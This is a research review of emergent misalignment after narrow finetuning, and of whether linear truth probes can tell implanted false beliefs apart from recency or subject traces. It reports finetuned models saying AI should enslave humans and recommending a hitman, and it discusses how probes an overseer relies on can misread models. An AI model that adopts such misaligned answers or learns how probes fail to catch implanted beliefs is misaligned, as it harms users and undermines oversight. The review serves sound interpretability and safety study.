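Villegas-Suarez and colleagues were interested in a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The resulting model claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. It gave misaligned answers to selected questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Fine-tuning the newer GPT-4.1 produced a rate of about 50%.

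The same insecure code did not have this effect when users in the training data asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggested that the assistant's apparent intent in that data, rather than the code alone, causes the effect.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on false answers with no harmful content can also make a model misaligned. When they trained on arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions rose from 4% with the least wrong training answers to over 60% with the most wrong. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became. The correlation was above 0.8 on these questions and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The models' general knowledge and reasoning held up well, so the training had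 not simply broken them.

Their explanation is internal inconsistency. A model that states one thing while representing another becomes misaligned because of the conflict.

The first experiment is weak evidence for this explanation, because the answers that were harder to believe were also more wrong. An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is harder to believe than one that puts it in Madrid, but it is also stranger and looks more like a deliberate lie. Any of these differences could have caused the misalignment.

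### One false fact taught in two ways

The second experiment comes closer to isolating belief because it taught the same false fact in two ways. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly believed, according to the truth probe. The other eight were all events from after the model's original training data ended, so it had no earlier belief for the new training to contradict.

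One of the 12 is that the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in 2016. The implanted fact is that Remain won by 52% to 48%. They used two kinds of system prompt to generate the training answers:

- **Instructed-false:** The prompt told the model to answer questions about the topic incorrectly, using the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false.
- **Immersive-false:** The prompt described a world in which Britain had stayed in the EU, with the consequences that followed, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

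The questions were the same for both and included indirect ones, such as whether a phone plan with EU roaming would work on a trip from London to Paris. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues discarded answers that hinted at the truth, and again removed the system prompts before fine-tuning, so the training data contained no instruction to lie. Any difference between the fine-tuned models therefore had to come from the wording and content of the answers.

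Both kinds of training taught the model to assert the false fact, so its answers could not show whether it believed what it said. The researchers used the truth probe to test this.

### Calculating surviving belief

They calculated the margin between the reference fact and the implanted fact as

surviving belief = (mean true score − mean false score) / spread of control scores

Here "true" means the reference fact and "false" means the implanted one. Dividing by the spread, which is a standard deviation over unrelated prompts, puts different facts on a common scale.

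The scores below are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Model | Mean true score | Mean false score | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| After instructed-false training | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| After immersive-false training | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.75 |

The original model strongly favours the reference fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues use "prior belief" for the strength of this preference before training. The instructed-false model favours the reference fact less, and the immersive-false model favours the implanted fact.

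The measure does not show how high either claim scored. Scores of 3.0 and 2.4 would also give 0.75, although both claims would then score as more true than the reference fact did in the original model. The result also depends on the spread. If training halved the spread to 0.4, the instructed-false result would double to 1.5 even if the two claims' scores stayed the same. The sign is safer to interpret than the size, because the spread affects only the size.

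### How surviving belief relates to misalignment

Among the instructed-false models, those with more surviving belief were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions.

Most of the immersive-false models had a surviving belief below zero, so the probe ranked the implanted fact above the reference fact. The immersive-false version was less misaligned than the other version for all 12 facts on Betley and colleagues' questions, and for 11 on the AISI questions, where the two versions tied on a fact about mitochondria. Misalignment also rose with surviving belief among the immersive-false models, with a correlation of 0.80, but it rose more slowly.

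Screening the training data would not have given the same warning. A safety classifier and a GPT-4o judge each flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any false-fact dataset they checked, but most of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice. Neither showed which of the two framings would misalign the model more.

### What the correlation says about the probe

These results are some of the best evidence that a truth probe can follow something like belief. In most of the immersive-false models, the probe ranked the implanted fact above the reference fact, which it would not have done if it tracked only world truth. But it still ranked the reference fact higher in some models, which tended to be the more misaligned ones. If it tracked only the trained assertion, it should have ranked the implanted fact higher in every model, since all of them had learned to assert it.

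The probe's margin correlates with answers about husbands and enslaving humans, which the probe was never fitted to predict, so the margin must carry some information about how the training had changed the model.

But the margin could predict misalignment without measuring belief. A probe that responded partly to what is true and partly to what the model was trained to assert could give the same pattern if the immersive answers taught the claim more strongly. Those answers present the false fact as part of a consistent world, which could strengthen the association between the subject and the new claim without giving the model a belief it would defend. Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth, such as arguing with the model or giving it an indirectly related task, would help distinguish belief from a stronger association, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not run them on these models.

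Prior belief is another possible explanation. A fact that the model knew very well might keep a larger margin after training, and false answers about it would also look more like deliberate lies. Surviving belief could then predict misalignment without causing it. The comparison between framings suggests that prior belief is not the whole explanation, because the same fact, with the same prior belief, produced different amounts of misalignment under each framing. However, the framings also changed the text of the answers. A word-count classifier could tell the two sets apart with 89% accuracy, although this fell to 60% on a fact it had not seen.

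At the same margin, instructed-false models were also more misaligned than immersive-false ones. If the margin fully captured surviving belief, and the conflict between belief and assertion were the only cause of misalignment, the two groups should have been equally misaligned. Either the probe misses part of what the models believe or something else about the answers contributes to misalignment.

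Misalignment might affect the probe itself. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers some indirect reassurance. It reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty benchmark from 56% to 46%. Steering the model along an honesty direction taken from the original model raised the score to as much as 79%, so the old direction could still steer the misaligned model. But this was a direction for honesty rather than truth, and a direction that still works for steering may not still read accurately.

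### Twelve facts and one exception

The correlations are based on very few facts. The model trained on a false fact about Pluto was more misaligned than expected from its surviving belief, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues exclude that fact from the 0.96 and 0.80 correlations when they compare the two framings. With 11 facts, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.96 runs from about 0.85 to 0.99, so a strong relationship is likely if the exclusion is fair. The interval for the 0.77 correlation on the AISI questions is much wider, from about 0.3 to 0.9.

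The difference in misalignment between the two framings was largest for the textbook facts about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean. It was close to zero for some facts from the news, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. If the textbook facts also had the largest margins, much of the correlation could come from the difference between textbook and news facts, and the margin might predict little within either group.

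Villegas-Suarez and colleagues do not explain the Pluto result. The result matters in practice because an overseer who relied on surviving belief would have expected less misalignment than the model showed.

### Other explanations for the misalignment

The case for reading the margin as belief depends partly on the idea that a conflict between belief and assertion causes misalignment. This is one of several explanations, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that they are hard to test against each other because they are based on different models, data and training methods.

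The main rival explanation is that training shifts the model towards a bad character it had already learned to imitate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active in misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that removing a small set of persona directions from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

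The two explanations can overlap. A model that recognises its training answers as false might infer that it is playing a liar, and keep doing so elsewhere. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on more wrong answers moved their models further along directions for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. But on this account, the model's disbelief matters during training, and the belief that remains afterwards may just be left over from that disbelief.

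A researcher could test whether continuing conflict or a changed persona causes the misalignment by training a misaligned instructed-false model further until it really accepted the false fact. If the conflict is the cause, the model should improve. If the earlier training changed its persona, the model may stay misaligned even after the conflict has gone. The experiment would need a control, because further training on almost anything might improve the model's behaviour.

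Telling the model during training that it answers trivia incorrectly also changes the outcome. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) created the trivia questions that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues later used. They trained GPT-4.1 on obviously wrong answers, with a system prompt saying that the model answers trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. The usual misalignment largely disappeared when they tested the model without that prompt. With the prompt, 11.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the model had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% when it had trained on another model's.

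GPT-4.1 presumably still knew that the trivia answers were wrong, so stating known falsehoods in training does not seem to be enough to cause misalignment in every context. The conflict account is consistent with this result if the model also gives wrong answers only when the prompt is present. But the result also suggests that the immersive-false models, which looked better on standard questions, might still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test for this.

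Other experiments do not find that more obvious errors cause more misalignment. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on bad advice, subtly wrong advice misaligned it slightly more than obviously wrong advice. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) also reports that misalignment rose quickly with the share of incorrect training data, especially when the errors were subtle. These results suggest that the link between disbelief and misalignment may not hold for every kind of false data. They do not directly contradict that link, because much of the advice was harmful as well as false, and the OpenAI researchers excluded absurd or satirical answers, which were more common after training on obvious errors.

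### The probe points in opposite directions

The two experiments also found opposite relationships between misalignment and how clearly the probe separated the truth from what the models were trained to say. In the graded-wrongness experiment, the probe separated trained answers from true ones least clearly in the most misaligned models. In the single-fact experiment, the most misaligned models were those in which the probe still ranked the reference fact well above the implanted one.

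Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe both results as internal inconsistency, but the disagreement is between the probe and the multiple-choice probabilities in the first experiment, and between the probe and the model's stated answers in the second. If a disagreement between any two readouts counts as inconsistency, the explanation becomes very hard to refute. And if the probe measures belief, as they assume in the second experiment, then the most misaligned models in the first came closest to believing their wrong answers, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

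The difference in training might account for this. A model trained to give absurd answers to over a thousand cooking questions learns a general way of answering, which could change how its activations represent any cooking answer, even one it has never seen. Training on a single fact might leave the rest of the model's knowledge, and the probe's direction, more intact. The probe could then track belief fairly well in the second experiment but be misleading in the first. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues do not specify whether they refitted the probe on each trained model, which also matters.

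Using the same readouts in both experiments would help test whether the margin measures belief. If the single-fact models with high surviving belief also preferred the reference fact in multiple-choice questions, that would support reading the margin as belief. If the single-fact models with surviving belief below zero preferred the reference fact just as strongly, the probe would have repeated its failure from the first experiment, and an overseer would have no good reason to treat a negative margin as a sign that the model had accepted the false fact.

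## Telling recent training apart from falsehood

A model learns an implanted fact after nearly everything else, whether or not the fact is true. If the activations record how recently the model learned a claim, a truth probe could respond to recency. A probe that scored recent claims as true would make a recited falsehood look like a belief, and one that scored them as false would make the model appear to be lying when it believed what it had been taught.

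### Six groups of invented names

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, looked for a record in Llama-3.2-1B of the order in which it was trained on different facts. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, such as when each was born and what they did, and replaced every name with an alias, either a random string or a phrase like "prickly cyan mouse". The model had no earlier knowledge of the aliases, so the researchers controlled when it was first trained on each one.

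They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned the model on one group after another, with five passes over each. They then asked the model a type of question that had not appeared in training, such as what an alias means, and recorded the activation at layer 13 of 16 just before the answer. They averaged these activations within each group to get six points, or centroids.

To find a direction for training order, they took the difference between the centroids of the first and last groups, as for a mass-mean probe. The centroids of all six groups fell along this direction in the order of training. The calculation guaranteed that the first and last groups would be at opposite ends, but it didn't determine the order of the middle four. A direction calculated from only groups five and six also put the earlier groups in the correct order.

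The researchers calculated the direction from two training runs, and it also ordered the groups in two other runs with different aliases. They suspect the direction already existed in the original model, because directions that each run created separately would probably not have lined up.

Averages can fall in order even when the individual activations overlap too much to tell apart, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues fitted logistic probes on some of the names and tested them on others. The probes distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy but were less accurate on neighbouring groups. When the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

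The result also held for small Qwen models and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoRA, where accuracy was about 85%. The researchers tested no larger models, so it is unclear how strong the signal is in models as large as the 70-billion-parameter one that Slocum and colleagues mainly used.

### Recency, exposure or familiarity

Training on an earlier group again, as a seventh stage, moved its centroid to the recent end. The direction therefore reflects how recently the model was last trained on a name, not when it was first trained on it. It also reflects the amount of training, because training on a group for fifteen passes instead of five pushed its centroid further towards the recent end.

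Names the model had never seen fell at the other end of the original direction. When the researchers drew a new direction from unseen names to seen ones, the groups again lined up along it in training order. The recency signal may therefore be a finer-grained version of a signal for whether the model recognises a name.

Other researchers have found familiarity signals easy to detect. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that probes can separate well-known names from fabricated ones in four Polish language models from one family. Probes fitted on one kind of name, such as athletes, also worked on cities, writers and musicians, with average AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99. Familiarity can also influence a model's behavior. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), steering a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model along a single familiarity direction could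 raise its refusal rate from 24% to 100%, or cut it from 73% to zero.

The word "recency" describes the signal least well after mixed training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their six-stage model for another 30 passes over all the groups shuffled together, which made every group equally recent. Refitted probes could still tell the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy for the random strings and 60% for the phrases. The difference apparently persisted because removing it would have done little to reduce the training loss, although keeping it didn't help either.

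A simpler explanation is that the model predicts recently learned material more confidently. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, an online post written partly in response to this work, shows that a linear probe on later-layer activations can estimate fairly accurately how well the model predicted the previous token. If recent material is easier to predict, a probe could use that information to infer the training order. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues had compared early and late names matched on output confidence, activation size and, separately, the probability of previous tokens. At most positions, matching lowered the probe's accuracy barely more than removing the same number of examples at random. Confidence may contribute to the signal, but it doesn't seem to account for most of it.

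### Marking a subject or marking a claim

For implanted facts, it matters whether the activations mark a subject or a particular claim about it as recent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by including every person in two training stages, with different questions about them in each. A probe could identify which stage had contained a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and the signal disappeared after mixed training. Most of the recency signal therefore seems to be tied to the person's name.

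This is fairly reassuring for the cake example, because the 350°F and 450°F claims have the same subject. Suppose recent training on cakes adds the same vector r to the activations for both claims. A probe with direction w then gives each claim the score

w·(a + r) = w·a + w·r

The extra term w·r cancels in the margin between the two scores, but it still affects classification at a fixed threshold of zero. If the scores were 1 and −1 before the shift and w·r is 1.5, they become 2.5 and 0.5, so the probe classifies both temperatures as true.

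A mark on the claim itself would affect the margin, since only the 450°F claim appeared in the new documents as the correct temperature. SDF repeats one claim across thousands of documents, so it might leave a stronger mark than Krasheninnikov and colleagues found.

The size of this bias would depend partly on the angle between the recency and truth directions. A standard truth probe is trained only on facts the model learned long ago, but some of these may have appeared in the model's training data more often than others. If true statements were more common than false ones in that data, the probe might learn to give familiar claims slightly higher scores. It would then give a heavily repeated implanted claim a somewhat higher truth score than it should. This is speculative, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't compare their recency direction with a truth direction.

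*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) makes a similar comparison between the truth probe and a probe for whether people in a past era believed a false claim. The two were almost perpendicular, so they were measuring different things. The same result for recency would help, but the size of the recency shift also matters. If w has length 1 and the cosine of the angle between w and the shift is 0.1, a shift of length 10 still adds 1 to the score.

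### A probe trained to catch implanted facts

The standard probe Slocum and colleagues used was trained without any implanted facts, and it classified most of them as true. They then asked whether any single direction could pick out the false implants while still identifying genuine knowledge.

They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and left another 20 facts alone. They used this smaller model because inserting 40 facts at once in the larger one would have taken much more computation. They then trained adversarial probes at layer 15 to separate true statements from false ones across all 60 facts, labelling each statement by whether it was actually true, whatever the model had come to believe.

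An activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, so some direction will separate almost any small set of statements, and a probe's success on the facts used to fit it would mean very little. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained each probe on 59 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every fact.

The probes detected most of the false facts implanted by SDF, including the subtle and egregious ones. But they classified as genuine all the false facts set after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five recent events set before it.

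Slocum and colleagues call the facts that passed "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge, which is a little stronger than their test supports. The test shows that a direction learned from the other 59 facts failed to pick out the remaining one. A direction learned from more facts, or at another layer, might still succeed.

The facts from after the cutoff are also a weak test, because the model had no earlier belief about them to replace. The three events from before the cutoff are stronger evidence, but three out of five is too small a sample to estimate how often such facts would pass.

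### Why some of the implants had to be true

The true implants are essential because they break the link between being false and being recently trained. Each fact in the experiment supplies a true statement and a false alternative, and training repeats at most one of them:

| Type of fact | Its true statement | Its false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 false implants | Not in the new documents | In the new documents |
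| 20 true implants | In the new documents | Not in the new documents |
| 20 facts left alone | Not in the new documents | Not in the new documents |

If we count one statement of each kind per fact, the new documents assert 40 statements, half of which are true. Half of the other 80 are also true, so a probe cannot use recent training to tell true statements from false ones.

Without the true implants, the documents assert 20 statements, all of them false. A probe could then label every implanted falsehood correctly by labeling anything recently trained as false, without misclassifying any true statement. This would look like evidence of the model's hidden disbelief, even though the probe had detected only the recent training.

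Slocum and colleagues also ran this version. Removing the true implants made it easier for the probes to catch the recent events from before the cutoff, although two of the five still largely passed. All the facts from after the cutoff passed again. Training on synthetic documents had therefore left a mark that the probes could detect, and some of the apparent detection of falsehood in this version came from that mark.

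The control doesn't remove every difference between the true and false implants. If the model already knew the true facts, their documents agreed with its earlier knowledge, while the documents for many of the false facts contradicted it. A probe could detect this conflict even if the model had since accepted the false version. This would explain why the facts from after the cutoff all passed, since they didn't contradict anything the model had learned before. But the same pattern would appear if the model still partly disbelieved the less plausible facts, so we can't tell from the probe's success which explanation is right.

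### What the adversarial probe picked up

To see what such a probe was using, Slocum and colleagues fitted a mass-mean version on all 60 facts and compared its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They then read the texts that activated the 20 features most closely aligned with the probe, whether positively or negatively.

Some of the features were predictable, such as those for false geographical claims and conspiracy theories, which counted against a statement being true. One of Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts, that Western intelligence agencies had faked the Berlin Wall, closely resembles a conspiracy theory.

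Two other kinds of feature were more surprising. One responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as lifting an elephant with helium balloons, and also counted against truth. The model may therefore represent some implanted facts a bit like thought experiments, which would suggest it doesn't fully believe them. The other kind responded to things being normal, conventional or cautious, and counted in favour of truth.

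The normality features probably reflect how the synthetic documents were written. Slocum and colleagues found that these documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, presumably because the false facts were surprising to the language model that wrote them. A probe could learn that surprising claims tend to be the false implants. The true implants would prevent this only if their documents used such words equally often. A model trained on these documents could pick up the surprised tone and still believe the claim.

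The feature analysis is suggestive at best, because it finds features that point in a similar direction to the probe but doesn't show that they were active on the implanted statements or caused the probe to reject them.

The models' own answers also suggest that an implanted fact can stand out without seeming false. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information, or in other conversations on true information, and asked them to identify it. The models named the implanted fact about equally often in both cases, so they seem to have named it because it stood out, not because they had recognized it as false. Training with both the document marker and added web text almost eliminated these mentions.

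### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Training can leave traces even in a model's activations on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) covers 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. SDF had implanted false facts in twenty of them, and the others had learned behaviours such as giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word.

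For each fine-tuned model, the researchers ran it and the original model on the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations. They translated this average difference into words. Depending on the model and type of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to what the model had been trained on. For one model trained on the false cake facts, they included "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers added the difference back to that model's activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about cake baking.

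They also gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The agent could send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified at least the general subject for 91% of the model organisms. The best agent without access to the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. More specific details were identified for 30% of the model organisms with the activation differences and 1% without them.

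Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by giving cake-related words a higher probability in any text. They tested this by removing the trace from the activations of three models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

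This trace mostly reflects the subject of the training, though it is easy to mistake for evidence about belief. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to find features that fine-tuning had changed. In a model trained on a false result of the Kansas abortion vote, the strongest feature for steering responded to words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "percent" and "turnout". These words would be just as common in accurate articles about the vote. The researchers examined only the top few features, so they could have missed a weaker feature for falsity.

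The trace also becomes much weaker when the training data are broader. In Minder and colleagues' tests, none of the agents could reliably identify even the subject of the training when the data contained equal amounts of synthetic documents and web text. Slocum and colleagues used the same proportion in their standard recipe, so their models probably carry a much weaker trace than these model organisms.

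In the smallest Llama model, adding web text also weakened the false belief considerably. But in the Qwen and Gemma models, it reduced the trace with much less effect on the belief. If the trace meant that the model doubted the fact, reducing it should have strengthened the belief.

### Detectable edits that a model still believes

The subtle facts are the clearest case in which the model seems to believe an implanted fact even though the edit is detectable. Adversarial probes detected these facts, including technical falsehoods like the one about Roman concrete. Yet SDF models used such facts in new tasks and usually defended them when challenged, so they believed them by the behavioural standard. The comparison is imperfect because Slocum and colleagues ran most of the behavioural tests on the 70-billion-parameter model, with one fact implanted at a time, but ran the adversarial probes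 on the smaller model, with 40 facts implanted.

Training can also leave a trace after a model has stopped using a fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned one fact and then ten others. They answered questions about the first fact correctly less than 10% of the time when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% of the time when they came as varied examples. In both cases, the original statement typically remained more probable than before the model learned it. A readout that detected only this raised probability would indicate that the fact was still there, even though the models often failed to use it.

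When an adversarial probe separates a recently trained claim from older knowledge, an overseer learns something about the model's history, but not whether the model believes the claim.

### Crossing recency with truth

Properly separating recency from truth would take an experiment in which the two vary independently. von Klinski and colleagues built test sets in which truth conflicts with likelihood, compliance or a character's beliefs, but they did not include recency. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) goes further, using a grid of medical claims in which truth varies independently of the strength of the evidence. Its main test is whether a probe can detect truth among claims with the same grade of evidence.

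Even a balanced grid can contain a confound, as it did in that work. Among the claims with high-grade evidence, the true and false ones came from different sources, so a probe could have told them apart by detecting the source. The researchers therefore relied on the claims with low-grade evidence.

For implanted facts, a researcher could start with a large set of facts that the model already knows and write a plausible false alternative to each. For each fact, they would randomly choose whether to train the model on the true or false version, and whether to do it early or late in training. The same generator should write all the documents, with similar lengths and equally few expressions of surprise. In a second model, the researcher could swap the early and late facts to check that the results didn't depend on which facts were assigned to which stage.

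The table gives the score that each kind of probe should assign to the claims the model was trained on:

| What the probe tracks | True, early | False, early | True, late | False, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World truth | High | Low | High | Low |
| Belief, if the model accepted the false claims | High | High | High | High |
| Belief, if it did not | High | Low | High | Low |
| Recent training, mistaken for truth | Low | Low | High | High |

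If the probe mistook recent training for falsehood, the last row would be reversed. The researcher should compare true and false claims within each stage, then compare claims trained early and late that have the same truth value. In their 60 facts, Slocum and colleagues balanced whether a claim was true against whether the model was trained on it, but they did not vary when the training took place.

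The first and third rows are identical, so the researcher would also need to test through behaviour how deeply the model believes each fact. It would help to include some true and false claims about events the model knows nothing about. The model would have no earlier knowledge to separate the true claims from the false ones, so a probe that could tell them apart would probably be detecting a difference in the documents.

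An easier test would be to keep training the model on unrelated material after implanting the 450°F claim, repeating both the probe and the behavioural tests at intervals. If the model still set ovens to 450°F and defended that temperature while the claim's probe score steadily lost its margin over the score for 350°F, the recency of the training had probably raised the original score. The researcher would have to refit the probe at each interval, because the extra training could also change the truth direction.

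## How fine-tuning disturbs the truth direction itself

Fine-tuning a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F changes weights that the model also uses for unrelated facts, such as those about cities and Spanish vocabulary. The probe scores for the two baking claims can therefore move for three reasons. The model's belief about baking may have changed. The truth direction may have rotated, so that true and false statements are as far apart as before but along a different line. Or true and false statements in general may have moved closer together, which makes them harder for any linear probe to separate.

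### Three changes that give a frozen probe the same scores

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. Before fine-tuning, true statements average (2, 0), false ones average (−2, 0), and the probe's direction is (1, 0). The 350°F claim, a typical true statement, scores 2, and the 450°F claim, a typical false one, scores −2. After fine-tuning, the same probe scores them 1 and −1.

If the model's beliefs about baking have partly changed, the two baking claims have moved to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while other statements have not moved. If the direction has rotated by 60°, true statements now average (1, 1.73) and false ones (−1, −1.73), but the frozen probe uses only the first number in each pair. If true and false statements have become less separable, all true statements, including the true baking claim, now average (1, 0), and all false ones, including the false baking claim, average (−1,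 0).

Refitting changes the probe's direction to (0.5, 0.87) after the rotation and leaves it at (1, 0) in the other two cases. Each cell below lists the score for a true statement, then a false one.

| What changed | Baking claims, frozen probe | Unrelated facts, frozen probe | Baking claims, refitted probe | Unrelated facts, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about baking | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
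| Direction rotated | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| Less separable | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

The frozen probe's scores for the baking claims are identical in all three rows. Scoring unrelated facts shows whether the change is limited to baking, and refitting the probe shows whether the direction has rotated.

A larger rotation would be more misleading. At 120°, true statements would average (−1, 1.73), so the frozen probe would score 350°F at −1 and 450°F at 1. The model would appear to have switched to representing 450°F as true, although it would still represent 350°F as true.

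The table assumes that every direction has a length of 1. Refitting a real logistic probe can lengthen its direction, which pushes the scores apart again without reducing the overlap between true and false statements. AUROC is unaffected because it depends only on how the scores rank. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 4 gives an AUROC of 0.998 and a gap of 2 gives 0.92. The spread in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' margin corrects for a general shrinkage only if the spread shrinks in proportion.

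### How far the direction turns

The best measurements of rotation are for harmfulness rather than truth. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from its larger R1 system.

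The direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROCs changed by at most 0.027 on prompts from the benchmark that supplied the training data and at most 0.053 on prompts from other sources. When a direction turns by an angle θ, a fraction cos θ of the separation remains along the old direction, and cos 35° is about 0.82. For the reasoning models, rotation alone would have left the old probes with 82% to 86% of the separation. They kept 88% to 98%, which is enough to rank most requests correctly.

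Fine-tuning may rotate truth directions more than the directions Tsatsos studied. Tsatsos found that those probes partly detect whether a request sounds harmful, and a model might keep representing alarming words the same way even when training changes its factual beliefs. But one experiment on models trained on false facts, described below, found a similar amount of rotation in truth probes. The cosine between the original and refitted directions was consistently above 0.8, an angle of less than about 37°. If that is typical, rotation can shrink the probe's margin between 350°F and 450°F but is unlikely to reverse it.

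Some probes degrade more. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe fitted on a base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as reinforcement learning on coding tasks progressed, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss. But a refitted probe may rely on different features, so these figures don't establish that rotation of the truth direction caused half the loss and lost information caused the rest.

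### Do false facts blur the line between true and false?

The experiment on truth probes used Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The experimenter trained each model on synthetic documents supporting one of three egregiously false claims: incorrect instructions for baking a cake, the discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, or the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. The experimenter then tested a mass-mean probe at the middle layer on 40 plain statements unrelated to the training, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games".

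Three further copies of the 8B model served as controls, each trained on 80,000 examples of other data. The table gives the probe's average probability of truth for the true and false test statements in the 8B models. (The experimenter calculated the gaps before rounding.)

| Training data | Examples | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
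| False cake instructions | 40,000 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False mathematics | 80,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Flight-booking dialogues | 80,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Assistant conversations | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Genuine mathematics | 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

In the 3B model, the gap fell from 0.86 to between 0.76 and 0.79. The gaps also shrank when the experimenter refitted the probe after training, so rotation of the truth direction is not the main explanation. The experimenter concluded that exposure to false facts specifically makes true and false statements harder to separate.

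The control with genuine mathematics is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. It reduced the gap by 0.13, more than the false cake instructions did and nearly as much as the average of 0.15 for the three false facts. The experimenter suggests the change of subject matter could explain this result. But synthetic articles about frozen butter or a new dwarf planet also change the subject matter, so the same explanation could apply to the false facts.

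The amount of training is another possible cause. In the 8B model, the gap fell more for false facts with more training documents, by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.21. The flight-booking dialogues show that a large number of examples is not enough to shrink the gap, though they may have taught the model very little. A better control would be synthetic documents about true facts, written by the same generator in the same style and number. Slocum and colleagues used such documents for their adversarial probes, but nobody seems to have used them to measure this gap.

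We also can't tell how much separability the models lost, because the experimenter does not report AUROCs, and the gap between average probabilities can shrink while the probe still ranks every true statement above every false one. In the 8B model, the gap narrowed mostly because scores for true statements fell, while in the 3B model those scores barely changed and scores for false statements rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. In both models, an overall shift in scores could explain part of the narrowing. I would not rule out that falsehood matters, but this experiment mostly shows that narrow training can make a probe less confident about unrelated facts.

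Sutradhar and Roger found a clearer loss when they tested whether models could tell real things from invented ones. They asked "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Orrenite is an invented mineral, which they paired with a real one, olivine. Their measure was the average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 invented ones:

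| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe facts in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The SDF models became much more likely to treat unfamiliar names as real, perhaps because their training documents confidently described things that do not exist. They did not become more likely to reject real things, and they were still good at recognising famous fiction such as Hogwarts, with a separation of 0.925 compared with 0.992 for the original model.

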